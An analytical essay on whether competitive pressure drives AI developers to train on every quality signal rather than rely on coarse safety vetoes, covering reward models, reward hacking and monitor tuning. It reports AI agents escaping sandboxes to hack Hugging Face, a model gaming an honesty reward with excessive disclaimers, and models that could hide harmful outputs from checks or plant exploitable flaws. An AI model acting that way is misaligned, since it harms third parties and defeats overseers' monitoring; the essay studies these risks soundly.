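# Competitive pressure to train frontier AI models on every available quality signal

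## Training signals and what oversight can check

Companies improve large language models by measuring the quality of their outputs and training on the measurements. A quality signal is any such measurement that a developer can turn into a training reward, such as an expert's opinion or a passed test. Some safety researchers want human oversight only to catch seriously bad outputs. Others doubt that frontier developers, the few firms that build the most capable models, would keep oversight this limited, because a firm that trained on richer signals would end up with a more useful product. The disagreement depends on how training uses a signal and how much information different signals carry.

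Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer takes a network with random settings and has it repeatedly predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. *bits per sample*, an essay on the efficiency of training, uses the example "The sky is". An untrained model might give "blue" a probability of 0.001%. Training strengthens whatever inside the model pointed towards "blue", then moves on to the next token. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) puts the training text for Meta's Llama 3 at more than 15 trillion tokens.

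A pretrained model knows a great deal but makes a poor assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how a pretrained Llama model continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. A version with further training answered in two sentences.

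That further training usually starts with imitation, in which the developer collects good answers and trains the model to produce similar text. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and an update makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The developer no longer needs someone to write ideal answers, but does need a score for every attempt.

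### From a preference to a reward

Zeng and colleagues give an example of where such scores come from. A student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One output suggests apologizing and proposing a new deadline, while the other advises the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. A human rater picks the first.

Raters choose between two outputs rather than marking each out of ten because people give marks inconsistently, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). Reinforcement learning needs far more scores than people could supply, so the developer trains a reward model, usually itself a language model, to predict how raters would judge an output, and uses its predictions as the scores.

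The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry formula. If the reward model gives output A the score r(A) and output B the score r(B), the formula sets the probability that a rater prefers A at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula for these percentages from a model in which a judge perceives each option's worth with some random error, so the judge may prefer either option when the two are close in worth.

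The developer fits the reward model by penalising it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. Suppose the rater chose the polite reply over the rude one. The penalty is about 0.13 if the reward model scored the polite reply two points higher, and about 2.13 if it scored it two points lower. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average penalty over a large set of comparisons.

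The formula uses only the difference between scores, as Lambert points out, so adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction. A reward model fitted purely to comparisons therefore ranks outputs, but its scores do not show overseers whether even the best output is acceptable.

The developer can then use the reward model to train the language model. The language model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the update raises the probability of the tokens in the higher-scoring answers. OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers can also repeat the process by collecting new comparisons of the improved model's outputs and refitting the reward model. The reward model remains a measurable proxy for what the developer wants, and training too hard against it eventually makes the outputs worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

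### Four sources of quality signal

Human experts can judge things that are hard to write down, such as whether an explanation suits its reader or whether software will be difficult to maintain, but they are slow and miss a lot. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors with a median of five years' Python experience review code written by ChatGPT. Reviews took around fifty minutes, yet AI models trained to write critiques caught more of the bugs planted in the code. The contractors did worse partly because they wrote shorter reviews and sometimes did not know the software library. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless".

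The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that people could often understand any single action of an AI system if they spent long enough on it. A developer with many actions to check has to limit the time spent on each, and that limit determines how subtle a fault reviewers can catch.

One way to avoid the expense of human raters is to use an AI grader, a model that scores another model's outputs. It often works from a rubric, a written list of criteria. Lambert reproduces a rubric for grading responses to a museum curator who wants ideas for an exhibition of mysterious artefacts. Some criteria are firm, requiring exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period. Others call for engaging language or a thoughtful selection, which the grader must judge for itself. AI judgement can be faulty. The AI critics that McAleese and colleagues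 trained sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, and did so more often than contractors working with a critic's help.

Graders also become less reliable as models train against them. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained models against graders about as strong as the models themselves. Quality, as judged by a much stronger model, rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred training steps.

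Automatic tests avoid the need for judgement by running the model's code or comparing its answer to a maths problem with the known solution. Reinforcement learning on such tests has grown quickly. Lambert calculates that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 5% as much computing on it for R1 as on pretraining, and that the share across the field has risen since. But a test covers only what its author thought to test. *bits per sample* notes that some models rank among the world's best in coding competitions yet leave foreseeable bugs throughout a codebase. Plenty of valuable work has no test; Ye and Benton mention diplomacy and moral philosophy. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024), a talk on experiments at OpenAI, raises the question of whether an AI system's actions harmed a person, which nobody would want to settle by running the experiment.

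Deployment metrics are figures recorded from a product in use, such as suggestions accepted, subscriptions kept, sales made and support tickets resolved. They come from real users with real tasks, and nobody has to pay a judge. But they record behaviour, which is only loosely tied to whether the product served anyone well. When a customer stops writing to a support bot, the ticket closes whether the customer's router now works or the customer gave up.

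### Coarse and fine-grained checks

A commenter on *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* describes a person reviewing an AI system's change to some software. The reviewer has to rate how good the change is and also determine whether it is harmful, for example because it opens a security hole. Checking for harm is coarse oversight, which only separates gravely bad outputs from acceptable ones. Rating the change produces a fine-grained quality signal, usually a ranking or detailed score, that separates good outputs from slightly better ones.

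Information theory puts rough numbers on the difference. One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. If a yes-or-no signal comes out "yes" with probability p, it carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A veto that never errs and fires on 1% of outputs carries about 0.08 bits per output on average. It provides about 6.6 bits when it fires, but the other 99% of the time it provides almost none, because that result was expected. A choice between two outputs that are equally likely to win carries 1 bit. A full ranking of eight outputs has 40,320 possible orders, so it carries up to 15.3 bits, reaching that maximum when every order is equally likely beforehand. The veto would provide about 0.65 bits over the same eight outputs, roughly a twenty-fourth of that maximum.

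A veto on gravely bad outputs also provides less information as the model improves. When only one output in a thousand is gravely bad, the veto provides about 0.01 bits per output.

Real judges can't always tell which output is better, and their errors quickly reduce the information in fine-grained signals such as rankings. If raters pick the better of two outputs 75% of the time, each choice provides about 0.19 bits of information about which one is better. That is about 0.09 bits per output, hardly more than the perfect veto provides. At 55% accuracy, which is barely better than guessing, each choice provides about 0.007 bits.

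Bit counts are only a rough guide to the value of a training signal. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to training as a whole. It estimates that a model is offered about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining, while a pass-or-fail task offers at most 1 bit after the model has written perhaps 10,000 tokens. Yet reinforcement learning works very well. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) treats this as a puzzle, because the counts predict that further imitation training on a model's own successful attempts should easily outperform reinforcement learning, which it does not. The counts are upper limits on what a model could learn, and they ignore what the information is about, even though learning that an output would have wiped a hospital's records matters more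 than learning which of two limericks is funnier.

The arithmetic supports only a narrower point. A veto does almost nothing for a developer whose model already behaves acceptably and who wants to make it a little better.

### Why ask oversight to do less

The case for coarse oversight rests on the limits of people's ability to evaluate AI outputs. The talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* describes AI systems taking on increasingly difficult tasks, while the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate does not rise to match. McAleese and colleagues expected that even seasoned experts would soon be unable to reliably assess model outputs. Developers can hire better experts for a while, but Leike expects them to run out of experts to hire.

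People may be able to recognise a disaster long after AI work becomes too advanced for them to grade. A company's directors might not know which of two tax strategies is cleverer but still see that one of them is fraud. On this view, people should stop trying to grade work that is beyond them and keep checking for disasters. *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* sketches an arrangement in which nobody has to rank anything. People judge a system's safety unaided, then judge it again with AI assistance, and the developer deploys the system only if they judge it safe both times.

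Disasters are not always conspicuous, however. McAleese and colleagues show a short program, written by ChatGPT, that should restrict access to the files in a single folder. It checks that a file's address begins with the folder's name, but a neighbouring folder whose longer name starts with the same letters also passes, so an outsider may reach files that should be off limits. Leike suggests that a capable model could plant flaws like this deliberately and exploit them later. Catching them can take as much expertise as ranking good code, even though it doesn't require fine judgments of quality. The claim that people can recognise disasters "long after they can no longer rank excellent work" is therefore a hope about people's abilities, and it probably holds better for some kinds of harm than for others.

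If safety needs only a coarse check in the form of a veto, as hoped, then rankings, rubric scores and sales figures serve to make the model more useful. Developers sell that usefulness, so a firm that didn't train on those signals would have a weaker product, while its rivals could still train on all of them. Researchers call this kind of sacrifice for safety an alignment tax. Given this competition, it is uncertain whether developers would limit themselves to the veto.

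## The argument that competition forces developers to use every quality signal

The case that developers would not stop at a veto draws on several writers. It is easiest to examine as a list.

1. A more useful model wins customers, and with them the money to build the next model.
2. Fine-grained signals make a model more useful, even when the signals are unreliable.
3. Rivals can train on the same kinds of signal.
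4. The harm from the signals' errors comes late, or falls on people other than the developer.
5. So developers will train on fine-grained signals, and any coarse check will sit beside a system that they have optimised for something else.

Lines 1 to 4 are premises and line 5 is the conclusion.

One commenter on *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* thought firms' desire for customers was almost enough to show that they would work on training models beyond human level. Once developers have workable methods, the commenter argued, it would be unreasonable for a profit-maximising firm not to make them a top priority. The commenter concluded that safety researchers could leave that work alone, since firms would do it anyway.

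The premise that rivals can use the same kind of signal is important because it means that a firm that ignores the signal will fall behind. If only one firm could use it, that firm would just be passing up an advantage by ignoring it, and a cautious firm might be able to do that. Rivals don't need identical data. A company's record of which code suggestions its customers accepted is private, but its competitors can collect similar records from their own customers.

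The premise about unreliable signals is the least obvious of the four, because it is unclear why a developer would train on scores it knows to be poor.

### Why an unreliable grader still pays

Suppose a poor AI grader's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with the true quality of a model's outputs. The scores would account for only 9% of the variation in quality (0.3 squared), and the grader would pick the better of two outputs about 60% of the time. Each choice would provide roughly 0.03 bits of information about which output is better.

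The developer has the model write 16 answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Assume that quality and scores follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve, in two dimensions), and measure both in standard deviations from their averages. The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve lies 1.77 standard deviations above the middle on average. With a correlation of 0.3, an output's expected quality is 0.3 times its score. The expected gain in true quality is therefore

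0.3 × 1.77 = 0.53 standard deviations

An answer that far above average is better than about 70% of the model's usual answers. The grader will still choose a below-average answer nearly three times in ten, but the developer only needs the average to rise.

A perfect grader would gain the full 1.77 standard deviations, so this grader delivers 30% of the possible benefit. Choosing among more answers can make up for some of the shortfall. A flawless expert who reads two answers and keeps the better one gains 0.56 standard deviations, and the poor grader matches that by choosing among 21. If the expert needs fifty minutes for each review, as McAleese and colleagues' contractors did, having machines write and score the 19 extra answers is probably much cheaper.

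A veto raises average quality far less. Even a perfect check that removed the worst 1% of outputs would raise the average by only about 0.03 standard deviations, around a twentieth of what the poor grader achieves. This estimate assumes that quality follows a bell curve, which may undervalue the veto. A disastrous output may be much worse than a bell curve would predict, and preventing one could be worth more than all the small improvements combined. But a customer who tries two products for a week will probably notice the small improvements and never see a disastrous output.

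To make the gain permanent, the developer trains the model on the winning answers or uses the scores for reinforcement learning, and can then repeat the process with the improved model.

Unfortunately, the same arithmetic applies to the grader's mistakes. Split the score s into true quality, q, and everything else that moves the score, e:

s = 0.3q + 0.95e

Choosing the best of 16 raises quality q by 0.53 standard deviations, but it raises the grader's error e by 0.95 × 1.77 = 1.68, about three times as much. If e is random noise, this does no harm, because the noise varies independently from answer to answer and leaves the model no pattern to learn. If e is a consistent taste, such as a preference for a confident tone, the model becomes slightly better and sounds much more confident.

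The calculation also assumes that the correlation stays at 0.3 however hard the developer selects. If so, more selection always helps, though with diminishing returns, and choosing among 64 answers gives a gain of 0.70. Ye and Benton's experiments showed that with real graders the correlation weakens as selection gets harder. The calculation therefore supports the premise for moderate training by a developer that knows when to stop.

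### Revenue can correct a grader but not a safety check

Sales are one way for a developer to find out that it has gone too far. A commenter on Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) argued that developers can ultimately judge capability by fairly easy objective measures such as revenue, and later perhaps the world's production of chips and electricity. The commenter said that developers have only human judgement, which may be faulty, to evaluate alignment, meaning whether a system pursues the goals its developers intended. The commenter added that capability researchers can always recover from a failure and try again, which isn't true of alignment. Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, replied that he basically agreed and was very worried about the least cautious developers pushing forward prematurely.

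The same asymmetry applies to training signals. A company's total revenue is too slow a signal to train on directly, and it doesn't show which of a billion outputs earned the money. But the company can use revenue to test other signals. It can test an AI grader without knowing how accurate it is by training one version of a model with the grader and one without, offering both to customers, and keeping the grader if the first version sells better.

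No comparable test exists for a veto on grave harms. If the veto stops working, sales may even rise for a while, because the product refuses less often. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, explains part of the difficulty. Nobody can safely put an advanced AI system where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Researchers have to study proxies such as honesty instead, and some of the work involves tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Wei Dai, who has long written about AI risk, similarly worries that seemingly well-aligned AI systems that can't reliably solve hard alignment problems might produce solutions that only look good, both to people and to the systems themselves.

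This is a difference of degree. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the alignment research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods. Revenue is also an imperfect guide to usefulness. People buy things that do them no good, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has described whole societies drifting towards whatever is easy to measure. Still, a firm will hear from its customers if its grader makes the model annoying, but it may not find out about a flaw in its safety check.

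### The path of least resistance

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra explores where these incentives could lead. She imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex through "human feedback on diverse tasks", meaning reinforcement learning on a wide variety of difficult tasks, with rewards based on human judgement and other measures of performance. Alex might earn reward for writing software that runs efficiently, has good style, and has no bugs that a compiler or reviewer can find. Its reward for business advice might depend partly on how promising the advice sounds and partly on how well it works when people follow it.

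Cotra treats this as the baseline because it requires nothing fundamentally new. A team with a suitable network, enough computing power and the money for a huge amount of human labour could start right away. Her *Appendices* compare the baseline with debate and amplification, two proposals for splitting a question too hard for people into smaller ones they can answer reliably. Even if these methods work, they may need more computing power or data than the baseline, because it could be "much easier to acquire knowledge than to explain or justify it to humans". In that case, Cotra writes, there could be a lot of pressure to "cut corners" and go back to something like the baseline.

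That remark concerns supervision that is expensive to carry out, so it applies only indirectly to coarse oversight. A veto may be quite cheap to run, but leaving the rankings, rubric scores and sales figures unused costs money.

Cotra also lists harms that people tend to underweight, and these fit the premise about late or displaced harm. People like quick fixes that do harm later, such as diet pills and subprime loans. They underinvest in avoiding rare disasters, and they are slow to deal with damage spread thinly over many people, such as air pollution. Alex might earn high reward by making Magma's supply chain more efficient from day to day while leaving it less able to survive a rare shortage. In Cotra's story, the rewards become cruder once AI systems do most of the research, because people can no longer judge individual decisions and instead rely on observations such as whether profits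 are going up.

Other errors do not fit the premise. If a model deletes a customer's entire codebase, the developer will probably hear about it the same day. Cotra expects ordinary safety training to deal with most such problems, and notes that a company has to solve them before its model is commercially viable. Competition therefore gives developers a reason to do some safety work. The premise holds only for errors that raters and customers don't notice in time, or that hurt somebody who isn't a customer.

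Cotra's argument about Magma starts from three assumptions. The first, "racing forward", is that companies train the most powerful models they can and do not pause before those models become dangerous. The second, "naive safety effort", is that they work hard on everyday safety but take only basic and obvious precautions against an AI takeover. She says she makes these two assumptions to give the discussion a starting point, not because she believes them, so she is not forecasting that companies will behave like Magma. The third is that the training method will scale to systems that can transform science, which she finds plausible enough to focus on.

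She suspects the racing assumption might be accurate, because somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, will try to build enormously powerful systems if it is possible, and everyone else will feel some pressure to get there first. But her essay is weak evidence that competition will force developers to use every quality signal, because she assumes a race and works out what would follow.

### Whether careful supervision can sustain itself

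Ought, which was building an AI research assistant called Elicit, took a more hopeful view in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). It contrasts two ways of training an AI system. Outcome supervision rewards the final result, however the system reached it, while process supervision rewards steps that a supervisor understands and approves. For example, an AI business adviser trained on outcomes would learn which product launches and hiring decisions had led to good returns, whereas one trained on process would learn to recommend decisions that a human supervisor judged wise in advance, after evaluating them thoroughly with AI tools.

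Ought expected both approaches to be self-reinforcing, so that a system built in one way would tend to stay that way. With outcome supervision, for example, suppose a developer builds a question-answering system from three parts, which write search queries, extract relevant passages and summarise them. The developer can almost always get better results on any one metric by training the system end to end, which means adjusting all the parts together to improve the final score. The parts then drift away from their original jobs until nobody can interpret them separately, and restoring their original roles would mean accepting a lower score.

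For process supervision, Ought imagined a kind of internal review within an advanced system. One part proposes a change because it would improve some metric. Another weighs the costs and benefits, and rejects the change if it would leave any component without a clear role of its own. Ought conceded this looked like the more fragile mechanism. It protects only individual systems, and it needs a fairly sharp distinction between components that have a clear role and those that don't.

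Ivan Vendrov, in a comment on the post, agreed that such a reviewer would keep a system understandable, but asked why its maintainers would ever add one. In any concrete deployment, he wrote, they "would face strong pressure to optimize end-to-end for the outcome metric".

The objection also applies to coarse oversight. A developer that kept rankings and sales figures out of training would be maintaining a similar rule, and its own engineers could measure how much better the product would be without it. Opponents of the rule could challenge it at every product meeting, and the developer would have to reject every challenge to keep it.

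Vendrov saw another way for process-based systems to win. A company that makes robotic arms could train one network to turn camera images directly into movements, or it could connect a general-purpose vision network to a general-purpose action network. The second design is probably much cheaper, because many applications can share the cost of training each network. Another comment in the thread pointed out that a system optimised only for its results in training may misbehave under new conditions, which would worry its maintainers for selfish reasons. Considerations like these limit the pressure to optimise everything, even for developers without ethical concerns.

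One commenter in the thread also questioned whether process supervision is the safer choice, suggesting that the failures of a machine-learning system optimised for a known outcome might be easier to predict than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. If so, people might do more good by spending their limited supervision time on specifying the outcome better. A more accurate quality signal would then itself be a safety measure, so a developer that refused to use one would not necessarily be acting cautiously.

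In 2022, Ought thought that either process or outcome supervision could still prevail, although end-to-end training had already replaced more structured systems in computer vision and language processing. It expected people to switch to process supervision for the most important uses if early advanced systems caused trouble and process supervision was practical by then. Outcome supervision has since become more common. The reinforcement learning on test results that Lambert describes is a fairly pure form of it.

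### Three claims that need different support

People in this debate often treat as one three claims that each need their own support: that developers will use fine-grained signals, that the resulting models will exploit the signals' errors, and that a coarse check will miss the problem or become weaker.

**Developers will use fine-grained signals.** This claim needs all four premises. The signals have to improve the product, and customers have to reward the improvement. If rivals couldn't follow, a firm might be able to hold back, and if the errors quickly hurt the developer, the improvement might not be worth having. Even with all four premises, the argument shows only that developers are under pressure to use the signals, not that they have to. The commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought that society could resist the pressure only through norms and laws, which assumes that it can be resisted.

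Developers do train on flawed signals, sometimes without realising it. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* (2026) quotes the company's account of its training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns reward. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to these environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after fixing them. Sceptics of restraint can point to how many faulty rewards had got into training at a company that invests heavily in quality control, though their opponents can reply that Anthropic stopped using them.

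**Models will exploit the errors.** This claim doesn't depend on competition. A monopolist or a government laboratory that trained equally hard on the same grader should get the same result. The claim requires only that the signals are unreliable, which is part of premise 2, and two conditions that the numbered argument omits. The errors must be consistent enough for a model to learn, and the developer must train long enough for the model to learn them.

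*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes one way this could happen. If the rewards are wrong on some tasks, training can reinforce reward hacking on those tasks, and the model may then do the same on new tasks in deployment. Reward hacking has become substantially worse and more sophisticated as developers have scaled up training, according to *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026). In February 2026, Anthropic threw away three days of training on its model Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had been earning a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats.

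Hiring better judges may only change which errors a model exploits. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s, with the brightest scholars of the age as evaluators. Alex would still have earned more reward by hiding or fudging a discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun.

This claim is in some tension with the premise that unreliable signals make a model more useful. A model that exploits its grader badly enough stops being useful, which gives its developer good commercial reasons to repair or drop the grader. The argument therefore depends on a middle range, in which a model has learned its grader's errors but still sells. The best-of-16 example falls in that range because quality rose slightly while confidence rose much more. Experiments on flawed rewards would have to determine how wide the range is.

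The four premises don't show that the coarse check will miss the problem or become weaker, because none of them concerns what a check can detect. If a model has learned only to add too many disclaimers, a check for grave harm should let its answers through, and the check and the training signals are dividing the work as planned. Showing that the check will miss something important requires a further premise, that the errors a model learns can build up to grave harm or conceal it.

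In Cotra's scenario, when the developer, Magma, catches its model, Alex, misbehaving and penalises it, training favours whatever misbehaviour Magma cannot catch. But this happens only if the developer uses the results of its checks in training. Anthropic appears to have had this danger in mind when it built an automatic monitor for its riskier training environments in 2026, because it modified the monitor to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

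Competition can also lead a developer to weaken the check, which is different from the check missing something. For example, a veto that blocks 3% of outputs to catch the 1% that are gravely bad also blocks two good outputs for every bad one, and customers who wanted those good outputs may go to a rival with a looser veto. The premises about customers, rivals and late harm therefore bear on how strict a veto the developer keeps. They would apply even if the developer had never trained on rankings, and a developer could train on every signal it can find without loosening its veto.

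## The argument that a coarse safety check can stay separate

A defender of coarse oversight can accept that developers will train on every signal they find, and question whether that is a problem. Restaurants compete on flavour, price and reviews, and a health inspector can still close a kitchen without judging how the food tastes. Similarly, a developer could use all the rankings, rubric scores and sales figures it likes, provided that someone outside the product team keeps the power to reject gravely bad outputs or stop a release.

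A developer gives up much less by keeping a coarse safety check separate from training than by leaving quality signals unused. The developer pays to run the check and loses the outputs it blocks, but keeps the usefulness the model gained in training. A rival that skipped the check would gain only a small advantage.

The arrangement fails if flawed signals make a model dangerous in ways a check would miss, not just worse at its job.

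### What a flawed reward does to a model

Two researchers disagreed about this on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety discussion. Zach Stein-Perlman had posted an off-the-cuff explanation by Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, of how debate works. In Shah's example, a model produces two outputs and two AI debaters each argue for one of them. A judge picks the winning debater, who earns a reward of +1, while the loser gets −1. The developer can also train the model on the judge's preference between the outputs. Shah wanted a reward signal "that the AI cannot hack".

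A reply, almost certainly by Buck Shlegeris of the safety group Redwood Research (his name is on the follow-up questions), separated the reasons for wanting such a signal:

- **Motives.** Bad rewards might teach a model to scheme, meaning to work secretly against its developers while appearing to cooperate, or to plan far ahead for reward. Shlegeris agreed that bad rewards make serious misalignment more likely, but doubted that the effect was overwhelmingly strong.
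- **Dangerous exploitation.** A model might do something catastrophic simply because a flawed reward favoured it. Shlegeris was not convinced that this mattered much, because earlier models would have exploited flawed rewards in bad but survivable ways, and developers would have noticed.
- **Lost usefulness.** A model that exploits its reward does its job less well than it could. Shlegeris thought this was the most important reason to study better oversight.

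If Shlegeris is right, developers have commercial reasons to repair most flawed signals. The safety researcher Fabien Roger reached a similar conclusion in a thread collected in *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*. Roger guessed that if debate improved the average quality of feedback, people working on capabilities would notice and adopt it, so safety researchers would not need to speed up its adoption. Roger made an exception for subtle reward hacking that does not show up when developers measure feedback quality, and this exception covers most of the other side's concerns.

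Shah replied to Shlegeris that the effect on a model's motives could be large, but was very uncertain about this. Shah was less worried about models exploiting a flawed reward. Shah agreed that such exploitation would not come as a surprise, but did not expect scheming to be a surprise either, though Shah thought a surprise was somewhat more likely with scheming.

Shah also saw a safety benefit in better signals. A smaller model trained on them could be as competent as a larger one trained on worse signals, and Shah thought smaller models were less likely to scheme. On that view, a developer that chose not to train on a good fine-grained signal and used a bigger model to reach the same competence might end up with the more dangerous system.

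### Whether milder failures give enough warning

An incident in July 2026 seriously tested Shlegeris's early-warning argument. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with an evaluation called ExploitGym. AI agents running in separate sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) tried to cheat by finding the answers. They got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, write that around 1,200 agents were on an unauthorised message board and around 700 joined the attack.

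OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces part of this to training. During a run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code and probed the limits of their tools, and training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more inclined to use similar techniques in the evaluation. Controlled experiments on reward hacking can test that link better than a single incident can.

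Milder cases did come first, as Shlegeris expected. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. But the leaders who responded to a security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or grasp what communication between agents meant. The security team removed exposed credentials, blocked one route to administrator access and rebuilt the affected software store, which happened to wipe the board. By 8 July the agents had made a new one. They were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to them came on 19 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the main findings that OpenAI did not know about the hacking. OpenAI also missed the increase in cheating during training until it went back over the records.

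Shlegeris could fairly answer that the whole incident was a milder case, since nothing catastrophic had happened and OpenAI still changed course. The company called it a "warning shot", quarantined the model, delayed its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and put much more computing power into monitoring models' written reasoning.

A warning helps, though, only if it reaches someone who can act on it and who understands its cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue and only later concluded that models had resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Rebuilding a software store is a sensible response to a security problem, but it doesn't change a model's tendency to look for ways around its restrictions.

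Roger had described this pattern in general terms when summarising Shah's view of a different training problem, and Shah called the summary broadly accurate. People notice failures in a released product and patch each one, without seeing that the failures share a cause in training. Shah's example was a coding model that learns to leave out error checks because its programs respond faster without them, and each resulting crash might look like an ordinary bug.

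A commenter on *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment* showed the same optimism about debugging and predicted that big AI companies would very soon correct the dishonesty of o3, an OpenAI model. The commenter reasoned that a model that can learn to get the right answer in maths can learn that lying and cheating are bad, since feedback on both is readily available. Companies may have dealt with o3's particular lies, but by August 2026 *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* described the Hugging Face attack as egregious misalignment, the result of a trend that its author had seen starting a year earlier.

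The early-warning argument therefore still holds as a claim about the order of events, but it is a much weaker reason to expect that developers will fix the underlying problem in time.

### Customers and pretraining as limits on the pressure

Competition might also push developers towards flawed signals less than the pressure argument assumes, because customers punish products that behave badly. In 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of ChatGPT. But this works only when people can tell that something is wrong. OpenAI's automatic code reviewer, an AI model that reads proposed software changes and comments on possible bugs, shows how difficult that can be.

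In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) said that OpenAI had hired very experienced software engineers to evaluate these comments, and that even they found it hard to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was correct. Trębacz had dismissed comments on her own old code several times, only to find after an hour of digging that the reviewer was right. A customer deciding whether to renew a subscription is unlikely to spend an hour checking a comment.

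Another reply is that a model already learns a great deal in pretraining. If rough supervision is enough to draw out that knowledge, finer signals add little, and a developer could leave them out of training without losing much.

The code reviewer partly supports this argument. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5, a general-purpose OpenAI model, found many serious bugs even when it could see only the changed lines and a little surrounding code, but it also raised many false alarms. Giving it the whole codebase and letting it run the code helped it catch more critical bugs with fewer false alarms, without any new training signal. Training it specifically for code review then further reduced the share of incorrect or unimportant comments.

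Much of the ability to find bugs was therefore already there, and further training helped the model judge which findings deserved a person's attention. This modest technical gain may have large commercial value, because Trębacz and colleagues expect people to bypass a slow or noisy reviewer. Developers are also spending a rising share of their computing on reinforcement learning, as Lambert documented, which suggests that they do not regard rough supervision as enough.

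Pretraining could even make fine-grained signals more attractive. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Shlegeris raised the possibility that larger models will learn more from each example in reinforcement learning. The best strategy might then be to collect far fewer judgements and spend far more on each, so a developer would want a few very careful rankings from its best experts.

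### How false alarms create a reason to loosen the check

Developers who keep the check separate from training still have to decide how strict it should be. Suppose a company's models produce 1,000,000 outputs, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. A check that catches 90% of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones raises 900 true alarms and 9,990 false ones. About 92% of its alarms are false, even though it correctly passes 99% of harmless outputs, because harmless outputs are so much more common.

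If the check blocks everything it flags, customers lose about eleven good outputs for each harmful one it stops. If people instead spend ten minutes reviewing each flagged output, they need 1,815 hours, or roughly two hours for each harmful output they find.

A looser setting might catch 60% of harmful outputs and wrongly flag only 0.1% of harmless ones. It would raise 600 true alarms and 999 false ones, 85% fewer in total. The number of harmful outputs that get through would rise from 100 to 400. Customers and reviewers would notice the relief from false alarms within days, but nobody would receive a message about the 300 additional harmful outputs.

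The company could keep the strict setting and pass flagged outputs to a slower second check. If that check also caught 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first check's, the two together would flag 810 harmful outputs and about 100 harmless ones. That ratio is far better than either check achieves alone, but the combination would miss 90 more harmful outputs than the strict check alone.

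But the second check also takes time. Shlegeris pointed out that AI agents might have to wait for its result before taking a potentially catastrophic action, which could make them substantially less efficient. A rival whose agents did not wait would finish sooner.

The same arithmetic shows why Shah's concern about motives matters. At the strict setting, the check raises 900 true alarms and lets 100 harmful outputs through. Suppose training on flawed signals raised the share of harmful outputs from 0.1% to 0.5%. Five hundred would get through, but true alarms would rise to 4,500, and the company would know that something had gone wrong. Now suppose the share stayed at 0.1% but the model learned to disguise its worst outputs, so that the check caught only half. Again 500 would get through, but true alarms would fall to 500, so the model would seem safer on the company's charts.

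### How OpenAI tuned its code checkers

Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for deciding which bugs the reviewer should mention. They want comments that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

In the example with the strict check, an alarm has about an 8% chance of being correct. By this formula, raising it is worthwhile only if stopping a harmful output saves more than about 12 times the cost of examining an alarm plus 11 times the cost of a false one. A leak of hospital records would easily meet that threshold if the company counted the patients' losses, but might not if it counted only its own. The formula doesn't specify whose costs to include, and competition gives a company little reason to include everyone's.

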